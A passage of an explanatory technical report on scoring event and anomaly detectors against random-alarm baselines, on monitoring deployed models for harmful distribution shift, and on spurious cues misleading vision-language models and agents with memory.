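This happens because the general test's alarms come in runs. Two successive windows of 20 readings share 19 of them, so if one triggers an alarm, the next probably will too. Further alarms during the same event don't count as extra hits, whereas the monkey's alarms are spread out and get 20 separate chances to hit. In the extreme case, a no-skill detector that made one random choice for each block of 20 moments, with the blocks aligned to the start of the event, would have a hit rate of 5% instead of 64%, with the same false alarm rate. When the researchers checked this explanation by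 drawing new data for every window, the general test beat the monkey at every false alarm rate. A score for detectors therefore has to take into account how well random alarms would score.

### When other things also change

In a second simulation, the stream consisted of noisy images of 100 × 100 pixels, and the event was the appearance of a small pyramid of bright pixels. The targeted detector used a classifier trained on 10 boxes of 10 × 10 pixels that contained the pyramid and 10,000 that didn't. It scored all 8,281 possible boxes in each image and kept the highest score, so it could detect the pyramid anywhere. The general detector compared each pixel with its earlier average and used the largest difference. When the images contained only noise and pyramids, the targeted detector made no measurable errors.

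Stuetzle and colleagues then added an inverted pyramid, an object nobody wanted reported. It came and went so often that at more than four fifths of event-free moments, it had appeared or vanished within the two windows. The targeted detector stayed close to perfect, but the general one got worse. Making the objects stand out more from the noise helped the general detector only at high false alarm rates, presumably because it also made the unwanted changes easier to detect.

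This case is deliberately extreme, to show the benefit of targeting, and it has only one kind of uninteresting object. A real stream has many, and some will resemble the event. The classifier in a targeted detector is also a learned recogniser, so it can learn shortcuts such as the hum. The labels make the detector insensitive to changes that occurred without the event in the training data, but not to changes that accompanied the event.

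### Detectable change and important change

Medical researchers have a clear way to separate real changes from changes that matter. Patients fill in the same questionnaire about pain or disability before and after treatment, and their scores rise or fall by a few points. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) argue that the field had confused the threshold for a real change with the threshold for a change that matters.

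The smallest detectable change depends on the precision of the questionnaire. If a patient's condition stays the same, repeated scores still vary, and the standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of that variation. A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large. For 95% of patients who haven't changed, the difference will be smaller than

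1.96 · √2 · SEM

The minimal important change depends on people's judgement. Researchers usually find it with an "anchor", a separate question about whether the patient has improved. *Measurement properties of pulmonary function measurement and patient-reported outcome measures* asked patients with broken ribs to compare their chest complaints with those at the previous visit, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The minimal important change was the change in score among those who answered "slightly better".

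Suppose patients consider a change of 5 points important. Two questionnaires with different standard errors then lead to different conclusions:

| Standard error | Smallest detectable change | Observed change of 4 | Observed change of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | real but too small to matter | real and important |
| 3 | 8.3 | indistinguishable from noise | large enough to matter, but indistinguishable from noise |

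A change of 4 on the precise questionnaire is almost certainly real, but patients wouldn't consider a change of that size important. The true change could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.8, though, so an important improvement is still possible. A change of 6 on the imprecise questionnaire would be important if real, but measurement error alone could easily produce it. Collecting more data can lower the threshold for detecting a real change, but it doesn't change how large an improvement must be to matter to patients.

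The size of an important change is not fixed for a given questionnaire either. In one group of studies that de Vet and colleagues discuss, it was close to one SEM, and in another 2.3 or 2.6 times the SEM, partly because the first group counted "a little better" as important and the second required "a good deal better". Patients with severe back pain needed a larger improvement than those with mild pain before they considered it important. Cancer patients who reported feeling worse had considerably larger score changes than those who reported a comparable improvement.

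Researchers disagree about what to do when the important change is smaller than the detectable one. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, would discard any estimate of important change that measurement error could easily produce, but let researchers choose how strict to be. With an SEM of 3, the usual 5% level gives a bound of 8.3 points, which excludes the patients' threshold of 5. A 32% level gives 4.2 points, which keeps the threshold, but about 24% of patients who hadn't changed would appear to have changed by 5 points or more, up or down. They cite another group that recommends more reliable questionnaires instead. That is better where possible, because a stricter threshold misses patients who really have changed.

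The confusion has continued since de Vet and colleagues' paper. In *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found 39 terms for such thresholds in 318 research articles, which often gave too little detail for readers to interpret the numbers.

### Harmless and harmful shifts in a recogniser's inputs

Engineers who run a recogniser after its release receive the inputs at once, but the correct labels may arrive months later or never. Many therefore compare the latest inputs with a reference set, which the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls data monitoring. This can detect a shift in the inputs, but users care about whether the recogniser now makes more errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful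 if it raises the error by more than a tolerance that the user sets, and benign otherwise.

The same change in the data can be harmless for one recogniser and harmful for another. Suppose the share of the archive's clips with applause rises from 10% to 50% during a festival. A recogniser that is wrong on 5% of clips, whether or not they contain applause, will still be wrong on 5% overall. But if a recogniser misses 20% of applause and wrongly reports it in 2% of other clips, its error rate will rise from 3.8% to 11%.

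A small shift can also do great harm. When a technician replaces the faulty cable, the recordings sound almost the same, but a recogniser that relies on the hum now does no better than guessing. A monitor that ranks shifts by size would give this one low priority.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar mismatch between how a change looks and how much harm it does. They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, distorted new images in several ways and tolerated a rise in error of up to 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that consistently exceeded that limit, although to a person it is arguably the mildest. In a test with coloured photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

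They also tried tests for any departure from independent draws from a single source. They simulated two slow drifts in the data, one harmless and one harmful. The tests behaved much the same in both, even though they used the true labels and a score designed to reflect errors. The evidence from such tests can also shrink over time, as the shifted data become the norm.

A monitor that runs continuously has many chances to be wrong, and the formula for random alarms applies here too. If an engineer tests a fresh batch of data every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a confidence bound that holds at all times together. Their rule is to raise an alarm when

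L_t > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper bound on the original error rate, L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate since release, and ε is the tolerance. However often the engineer checks, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

### Monitoring with few labels

This rule needs correct labels for at least some recent inputs. Some methods detect shifts in unlabelled data, but *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind are prone to false alarms when a shift does no harm. The paper proposes a method intended to be more robust.

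Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels and many artificial ones from a second model. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

(error by artificial labels, unlabelled inputs) + (error by true labels, labelled inputs) − (error by artificial labels, labelled inputs)

The last two terms correct the second model's bias. Suppose the artificial labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled inputs and 7% on the labelled ones, and the true rate on the labelled inputs is 10%. The estimate is then 8 + 10 − 7 = 11%.

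In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. On photographs with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in the period tested. For a language model that answered questions, the error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the method that used only true labels.

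The artificial labels therefore shortened the delay by roughly 12% to 20%, a useful but modest amount. Both methods are slow partly because they track the average error since release. If a recogniser has an error rate of 5% for 600 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 200 steps to reach 10%, even if the engineer knows every label. Tracking this average suits lasting deterioration, but it would be a poor way to catch a sudden failure in a hospital.

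Estimates of harm can also go wrong if engineers misjudge the cause of a shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity may fall because customers really are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a faulty step in the data processing fills in zeros, in which case the customers are as likely to stay as before. Two common methods estimate performance without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the records have. Their average errors in estimating the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, were:

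| What changed | Assuming no loss of performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both had changed, an engineer would have done better to assume that performance had stayed the same. The faults were simulated, but they show why engineers need to know how the data reached the model as well as how much the data changed.

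An average over all inputs can hide harm to a small group. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring toxicity recognisers, therefore combines a measure of overall drift with separate signals for high-risk content.

### Who decides what matters

In all these methods, someone has to choose the events to label, the tolerance Δ or ε, or the wording of the anchor question. The choice belongs to the people who will bear the consequences of a missed event or a false alarm, but they may not agree. Flood and colleagues describe how researchers moved from a "minimal clinically important difference" to a "minimal important difference" because they thought the threshold should reflect the patient's experience rather than the clinician's. De Vet and colleagues cite a trial in rheumatoid arthritis in which five different anchors gave different values for the threshold. They also cite advice to report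 a range of reasonable values instead of a single number.

People who label events for a detector disagree for at least two reasons. Sometimes they make mistakes, and a majority vote can correct many of these. If three people label every clip and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But they may also disagree about definitions, such as whether players tapping their bows on the music stands counts as applause. More labellers won't solve this, because a vote imposes the majority's definition and the detector is marked wrong whenever it follows the minority's. The archive could keep each person's answers and test the detector against both definitions, which would at least show whether the choice makes much difference.

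Labels may also record what staff did instead of what happened. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm when a patient goes into shock, and it labels the start of each event as the time nurses called the emergency team. If a patient deteriorates at 2:00 and the nurses call at 2:40, an alarm at 2:10 counts as false and one at 2:45 counts as a hit. A classifier trained on these labels could also learn signs that the nurses were already worried, such as more frequent measurements. It would then be least useful when the staff had noticed nothing, just as the pneumothorax recogniser did better on X-rays with chest drains.

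Leest and colleagues point out that banks may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed payment. They distinguish the recorded label from the true outcome but leave label errors aside, because these affect only how engineers measure a finished model's performance. Label errors matter more for a targeted detector, because it also learns from the labels.

The records can even make a detector seem to catch every fraud. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, its detector flags 60 of them, and the bank investigates only flagged payments. If no customer complains, the records will show only those 60 frauds, so the detector's hit rate will appear to be 100% when it is really 60%. Retraining on these records would train the detector to treat the other 40 as legitimate.

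Stuetzle and colleagues suggest raising some alarms at random, so that operators who respond only to alarms have a chance to see new kinds of event. If the bank also investigated a random 5% of the unflagged payments, it would find two of the 40 missed frauds on average. It could multiply the number it found by 20 to estimate how many the detector had missed, but with so few cases the estimate would be very rough, and it would require almost 500 extra investigations.

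## How should an event detector be scored so that random alarms earn no credit?

Once the archive has decided what counts as applause and labelled a recording, it can score a detector by comparing the alarms with the labels. Random alarms will match some events by luck, and several widely used scoring methods give such alarms high scores. Most research on this problem concerns anomaly detection in time series, where the events are labelled stretches of unusual readings.

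### Precision, recall and two curves

The simplest scores treat every moment as a separate yes-or-no decision. Let TP be the number of event moments that the detector flags, FP the number of event-free moments that it flags, and FN the number of event moments that it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged moments that belong to an event, and recall is the share of event moments that the detector flags. F1 is low if either is low. Plain accuracy is of little use here. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* that anomalies often make up between 0.01% and 1% of the data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be at least 99% accurate on such data.

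Precision and recall depend on where the engineer sets the threshold for an alarm, but two curves cover all the settings at once. The area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, is the AUC used for the medical recognisers. The precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall. Researchers usually calculate its area as

Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold, from the strictest to the most lenient.

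A no-skill detector has an average ROC area of 0.5 on any data. Its PR area is close to the prevalence, because moments picked at random contain events in the same proportion as the whole recording. A PR area of 0.10 is therefore about 30 times the chance level if events fill 0.34% of the data, but no better than chance if they fill 10%.

### Point adjustment

If a recording has 10,000 moments, including ten events of 100 moments each, a detector that flags a random 5% of moments will on average flag 50 event moments and 450 others. Before F1 is calculated, point adjustment counts every moment of an event as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of them. The random detector has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one moment in a given event, and so of getting credit for all 100.

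| | Unadjusted | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Event moments credited | 50 | 994 |
| False alarms | 450 | 450 |
| Event moments missed | 950 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

A detector that flagged seven of the ten events in full and never raised a false alarm would have an F1 of 0.82. Random alarms score almost as high, and they reach 0.86 when the threshold is tuned to flag about 2.5% of moments.

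*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sensible reason for the rule, which is that one alert can be enough to start a human investigation. But the rule credits that one alert with 100 correct moments, while each false alarm counts as only one incorrect moment. An alert earns less credit when events are shorter. If the same 1,000 event moments were split into 100 events of ten moments each, the random detector's adjusted F1 would be 0.43.

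For several years, most papers on deep learning for anomaly detection used this rule, and some reported F1 scores above 0.9. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021, final version 2022), Kim and colleagues showed that under point adjustment, a detector that outputs random scores can easily appear to be state of the art. They also proposed PA%K, a stricter version that credits the whole event only if the detector flagged at least K% of it.

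### Benchmarks that one line of code can solve

A better formula doesn't help if the test is too easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a group that had published a detector called OMNI. They called a problem trivial if a single line of basic code could solve it. For Yahoo's 367 series, their line flagged a moment when the reading had changed unusually fast:

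|x_t − x_{t−1}| > u · m_t + c · s_t + b

Here m_t and s_t are the average and standard deviation of nearby changes, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. This rule, or a version that detected only rises, solved 316 of the 367 series. For 193 of them, the constant b alone was enough.

Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best constants for each series, so nobody could deploy this rule and expect it to work 86% of the time. The search does show how little is needed to separate Yahoo's labelled moments from the rest. They compare this to a classifier of mosquito photographs. If one line of code could tell two species apart, we would suspect that one set of photographs was in colour and the other in black and white, and we would trust the original classifier's score less until someone repeated the test without that difference.

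Progress is difficult to measure on a benchmark that is too easy. If simple rules can solve 316 series, only the other 51 can show that a complicated method was necessary. Some of the labels are also wrong. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical dropouts, but only one is labelled. A detector with a perfect F1 on such data must have reproduced the labelling errors, and Wu and Keogh would suspect a mistake in the experiment. Numenta's record of New York taxi journeys has five labelled events, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh thought at least seven others deserved labels just as much, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury decision. If a detector found any of those, the detection would count as a false alarm.

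Some of the collections also have many labelled anomalies near the end of a series, because machines often run until they fail. A program that always flags the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which every series has exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to locate it. In a series of 30,000 moments with an anomaly lasting 100, a random guess succeeds about once in 300 tries. Because every series contains an anomaly, the archive doesn't test whether a detector stays silent when nothing has happened, which they say needs a separate test.

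### The 2026 stress test

After Kim and colleagues' paper, researchers moved to other scores. Affiliation-F1 measures how close the alarms and the events are in time, according to *DQE* (2026). VUS-ROC and VUS-PR ("volume under the surface") widen each labelled event by a margin, calculate the area under the ROC or PR curve, and combine the results over many margins. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether no-skill detectors could do well on these scores too.

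Lyu used the 250 series of the UCR archive, where the median prevalence is 0.34%. The no-skill detectors had no information about where the anomaly was. They produced independent random numbers, random walks, a single spike at a random place, or regular spikes. Each series received ten attempts of each kind and one constant score, for a total of 41. Lyu also ran six real detectors, most of them established methods such as Isolation Forest and Matrix Profile, and used the best score among them on each series as the reference. The no-skill side succeeded if it reached 90% of this reference.

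The number of attempts made a large difference:

| Score | Median for one random attempt | Series where one attempt succeeds | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PR area | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% |

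When random alarms got a single attempt, all the replacement metrics held up reasonably well. When the best of 41 random attempts counted, affiliation-F1 did worse than point-adjusted F1, the metric it was supposed to improve on, under which random alarms matched real detectors on about 76% of series. Affiliation-F1 is vulnerable because it is so tolerant of mistimed alarms. A detector whose alarms were off by four times the length of the anomaly still scored about as well as the best real detector.

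This is a preprint by a single author, who also chose the six reference detectors. Lyu checked whether weak reference detectors had made it too easy for random attempts to succeed. On the series where random attempts succeeded under affiliation-F1 or the ROC scores, the real detectors had scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so better detectors could hardly have made success more difficult. The few successes under the PR scores came mostly from series where the real detectors had also done badly. The results vary between benchmarks, though. On SMD, a set of 28 series where the real detectors were strong, random attempts succeeded on no series under VUS-ROC, even with 41 tries. On Numenta's collection, they succeeded on 25% of series under VUS-PR.

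Lyu gets the 98% and 60% by picking the best of 41 attempts separately for each series. A researcher who runs a method with 41 random seeds is more likely to keep the seed with the best average over the whole archive, and luck mostly cancels out in such an average. Even if all 41 were random walks, whose ROC area can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, the best average over 250 series would be only about 0.54. The best-of-41 figures therefore better describe the risk of testing on one long recording, or of tuning each series separately, than the risk of ordinary seed selection.

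Yang and colleagues had already compared real and random detectors under more than 20 scores, and found that point adjustment and the Numenta benchmark's own score gave little protection against random alarms. Lyu points out that the study's lead author had co-written a paper proposing a rival to affiliation-F1. There is still no agreed standard. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a survey from October 2026, recommends the VUS scores and two revised versions of affiliation-F1. Lyu's results count against VUS-ROC when people select among many runs, but Lyu did not test the revised versions.

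### Why rare events keep precision-recall scores low

Of the no-skill detectors, the random walk did best on the ROC scores. A random walk moves up or down by a small random step at each moment. In a series of 30,000 moments, it hardly moves during an event of 100, so all the event's moments get nearly the same rank. That rank is about equally likely to be anywhere from the bottom to the top, so the ROC area is about equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one of ten walks has an area above 0.89 would then be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%, which is not far from the 60% in Lyu's results.

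If a lucky walk ranks the event above 90% of the event-free moments, its ROC area is 0.90. But almost 3,000 event-free moments still rank above the event, so a threshold low enough to flag the event flags about 3,090 moments, of which 100 are correct. Neither the precision at any threshold nor the PR area can therefore be higher than about 3%.

This protection weakens as events become more common. If events fill 10% of the data, the same luck gives a precision of 1,000/1,900, or 53%. The median prevalence in Numenta's collection is 10%, which probably helps to explain why VUS-PR did worst there. Because precision depends on prevalence, PR scores from datasets with different prevalence are not comparable.

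Comparing a PR area with the prevalence is also a quick way to read published results. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) tested 40 detectors without point adjustment on 350 series in which anomalies made up 4.5% of the data on average. Two transformer neural networks, AnomalyTransformer and DCdetector, had ROC areas of 0.50 and PR areas of 0.08 and 0.05, so they did little or no better than chance. A version of principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, came second in VUS-PR with 0.42. Park and Kang's own detector came first with 0.53. Its VUS-ROC was 0.89, which would have made the same alarms look better.

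### From a rate to a day's work

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take someone at the archive more than seven hours. Suppose a day's broadcasts contain 20 bursts of applause and the detector reports 18 of them with one alarm each. Then only 18 of about 104 alarms, or 17%, are correct. To keep false alarms to one a day, the rate would have to be below 0.0012%.

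In general, if r is recall, f the false alarm rate and π the prevalence,

precision = r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

Emmott and colleagues report that estimates of event prevalence in many security applications are one in 100,000 or one in a million. At one in 100,000, if a detector caught every event and had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The area under the ROC curve is a poor measure of this burden. It averages recall over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and most of those rates are too high to be practical. A detector can increase its area by improving recall at a false alarm rate of 30%, which would mean almost 26,000 false alarms a day.

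The rate per moment can also overstate how often the archive's staff would be interrupted. False alarms tend to come in runs, so 86 flagged seconds might be nine alarms of about ten seconds each rather than 86 separate alarms. A report should therefore also give the number of separate alarms per day.

### Near misses

If scoring requires an exact match, an alarm one second before the applause starts counts as false, even though it would be good enough for the archive. Many scores therefore accept alarms within some distance δ of an event. Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences*, show that this tolerance also makes it easier for alarms to match events by chance. They detected sudden rises in the number of German tweets containing the word "earthquake" and compared these alarms with the dates of severe earthquakes worldwide.

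With a tolerance of two days either way and alarms on about 10% of days, recall was 0.49 and precision 0.56. Even if the alarms had fallen on independently chosen days, an event would have had a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of an alarm in its five-day window. The real alarms came in runs, which lower that chance because several alarms often fall in the same window, so a fair baseline has to keep the runs. Scharwächter and Müller left the alarms as they were, shuffled the earthquake dates 10,000 times and scored each shuffle. No shuffle reached the observed recall or precision, so the detector did carry information about earthquakes. At wider tolerances, the gap between the real and shuffled scores tended to shrink.

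Salles, Reis and colleagues (2023), in *SoftED*, give partial credit instead. An alarm at time t_d for an event at time t_e earns

max(0, 1 − |t_d − t_e| / k)

where users choose the tolerance k. Each alarm can count for only one event, and only the closest alarm to an event earns credit. The rest count as false alarms.

Tolerance is much less dangerous when every surplus alarm counts against the detector. Suppose ten instantaneous events occur in 10,000 moments, k is 15, and a no-skill detector flags a random 5% of moments. It will earn about 49% of the available credit, compared with 5% under exact matching. But it will raise 500 alarms, giving it a precision of about 1% and an F1 of 0.02.

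The choice of k can decide which detector ranks first. Switching from exact matching to SoftED changed the top-ranked detector in 31% of cases across all the series tested. On records of infant deaths, where the events were lasting changes and exact matches were rare, the top-ranked detector changed in 74% of cases. The default of k = 15 readings is based on a statistical rule of thumb, not on how long users can wait.

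The formula also treats early and late alarms alike, which doesn't suit one of the paper's examples. In that example, a meteorologist must warn of a storm at least six hours ahead, so the paper sets k to six hours. An alarm exactly six hours ahead then earns nothing, while one at the moment the storm breaks earns full credit. For a warning system, the window of acceptable alarms should end at the last moment when people can still act.

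### Counting events and costs

The archive is interested in the number of bursts of applause it finds rather than the number of seconds, so it should count each event once. This avoids the inflated credit of point adjustment, but a detector that is always on can still get a perfect score. It hits every event, and it has no false alarms if a false alarm means an unbroken stretch of alarm that overlaps no event. Reporting the false alarm rate per moment alongside the hit rate per event fixes this, because the always-on detector's false alarm rate would be 100%.

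Even then, two detectors can catch the same events but differ in value because one catches them earlier. Wu and Keogh imagine a failing pump that spoils a batch every night for ten nights. Detecting the fault on the first night saves ten batches, while detecting it on the last night saves one. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) checked 37 existing scores against lists of required properties covering accuracy, delay and repeated alarms, and found none that met them all. It proposes two new scores that meet every requirement.

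A single formula may not be needed if users can say what errors cost them. Suppose a day contains 20 events, and take one false alarm as the unit of cost:

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 | 86 | 94 | 106 | 126 |
| Cautious | 12 | 5 | 37 | 85 | 165 |
| Always silent | 0 | 0 | 80 | 200 | 400 |

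The sensitive detector is the best choice if a miss has a weight of 20, but worse than having no detector if the weight is 4. Event-level F1 is 0.29 for the sensitive detector and 0.65 for the cautious one, whatever weights users choose. The Numenta benchmark lets users set such weights, but Salles and colleagues object that results are hard to compare when everyone can adjust them. Publishing the raw counts of hits and false alarms solves this, since readers can apply their own weights.

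### What a sound report contains

The archive could ask for the following from anyone who offers it a detector:

| Item in the report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score of random alarms with the same rate and the same runs, under the same rules | A score that comes from luck or a generous tolerance |
| Scores of detectors that are always on and always silent | A loophole in the scoring rule |
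| Score of the best one-line rule, and of flagging the last moment | A benchmark too easy to show progress |
| Number of runs, how the reported one was chosen, and the average and spread of all | One lucky run among many |
| A threshold chosen on separate recordings | A threshold fitted to the test labels |
| Prevalence, next to any precision or PR area | A misleading comparison between datasets |
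| Hit rate per event, typical delay and false alarms per day | A low rate that hides an unworkable number of alarms |
| Tolerance and costs that users set before the test | Scoring rules picked to favour the detector |

Lyu's main practical advice concerns the fourth row. Readers can't interpret a score from the best of an unknown number of runs, particularly a ROC area or affiliation-F1.

A detector can meet the requirement in every row and still respond to the wrong thing. Alarms triggered by the archive's hum would beat random alarms on any of these scores, so the detector also needs separate scores for applause without the hum and for the hum without applause.

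## Do large language models and the probes that monitor them make the same mistake?

Large language models and the probes that monitor them make the same kind of mistake, though not necessarily on the same inputs. Both follow cues that usually accompany an answer, even when the rest of the input contradicts that answer. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to detect properties such as deception. The language models themselves learn from huge and varied collections of text, and often of images, rather than from one archive's clips with one kind of label, but this variety does not stop them from following cues such as the hum.

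### Collecting real errors of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Nobody can list every correlation in its training data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes and worked backwards:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
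2. GPT-4o judged whether a spurious cue could explain each error and named the cue. It accepted 1,717 errors, and human annotators kept 194 of those.
3. For each remaining error, a language model described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

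For instance, a model can answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. The generated pictures would then show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. They serve the same purpose as the edited sentence pairs in the tests of BERT.

The resulting benchmark has 124 cues, each with the original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue. Some cues may have passed the last step by luck. If a cue made no difference and each of the three models was right half the time, any given model would still show a gap of 30 points or more in 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in 35%. That would be about 67 of the 194 candidates, so luck can't explain all 124. Some of the cases are also doubtful examples of a spurious correlation. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, looks more like an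 ordinary recognition error.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. These are the results for five of them, with ordinary questions from the same benchmarks for comparison:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
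| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

On the original photographs, all 15 models did worse than guessing. GPT-4o's score means little, because the researchers chose the photographs from its errors. The other models' scores are more informative, because a model that merely found the pictures hard would score about as well as guessing. Something must have drawn these models towards particular wrong answers, often the same ones as GPT-4o. The gap between scores on the photographs and on the ordinary questions exaggerates the effect of the cues, though, because a strong model had already failed the questions about the photographs, while the ordinary questions were drawn at random.

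All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so these scores are not evidence of how well 2026 models would do.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

The researchers then gave two models extra training on about 70% of the cues and tested them on cues not used in that training. The test set had only about 25 photographs, but they averaged the results over several runs.

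| Extra training | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Photographs with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

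Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because they had been relying on shortcuts to answer them.

The models may also have learned a new shortcut. In every training picture with a cue, the obvious answer was wrong, so avoiding obvious answers would have helped. If each question has either two or four options, a guessing score of 40.7% implies that about 63% have two. A model that always rejected the obvious answer and guessed among the rest would then score about 75%, close to what the retrained models achieved. They still answered most ordinary questions correctly, so they can't have followed this rule everywhere, but a partial tendency to avoid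 the obvious answer would explain both the gain and the loss. Testing the retrained models on the generated pictures without the cue, where the obvious answer is usually right, would help distinguish the two explanations.

A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and not rely on them, its accuracy on the photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about the level of guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by two points.

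### Coincidences in an agent's memory

A language model can also pick up a spurious correlation after training. Many agents (language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) store records of earlier tasks and retrieve those that most resemble the current one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies what happens when these records contain a coincidence.

In one of its examples, an agent does chores in a simulated house. If the chore involves heating something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to it. The type of chore is the common cause of both. The agent could instead learn the simpler rule of going to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. This rule would fail if the record came up for another reason, perhaps because the agent had to clean a cup that once stood next to the microwave. The agent might then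 store the pointless trip as a new record, which would make the coincidence look stronger the next time.

To check whether a common cause explains an association, the researchers measure the association again with the cause held constant. Let X be the content of the memory, Y the action and C the suspected common cause. For continuous variables, they use the partial correlation:

ρ_XY·C = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC · ρ_YC) / √((1 − ρ_XC²)(1 − ρ_YC²))

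Each ρ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.48, and their correlations with C are 0.8 and 0.6, the numerator is 0.48 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0, so the common cause C accounts for the whole association. For categories such as the type of chore, the researchers use conditional mutual information, which measures how much information X still provides about Y once C is known.

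They call a pattern spurious only if the association is significant at first and indistinguishable from zero once they condition on C. With few records, a real association could also become too weak to detect, so they add a second check. They replay the task with C fixed and again with C varying, and a spurious association should appear only when C varies. Replaying works well in a simulated house, but for stored conversations and shopping sessions, a language model has to rewrite the records instead.

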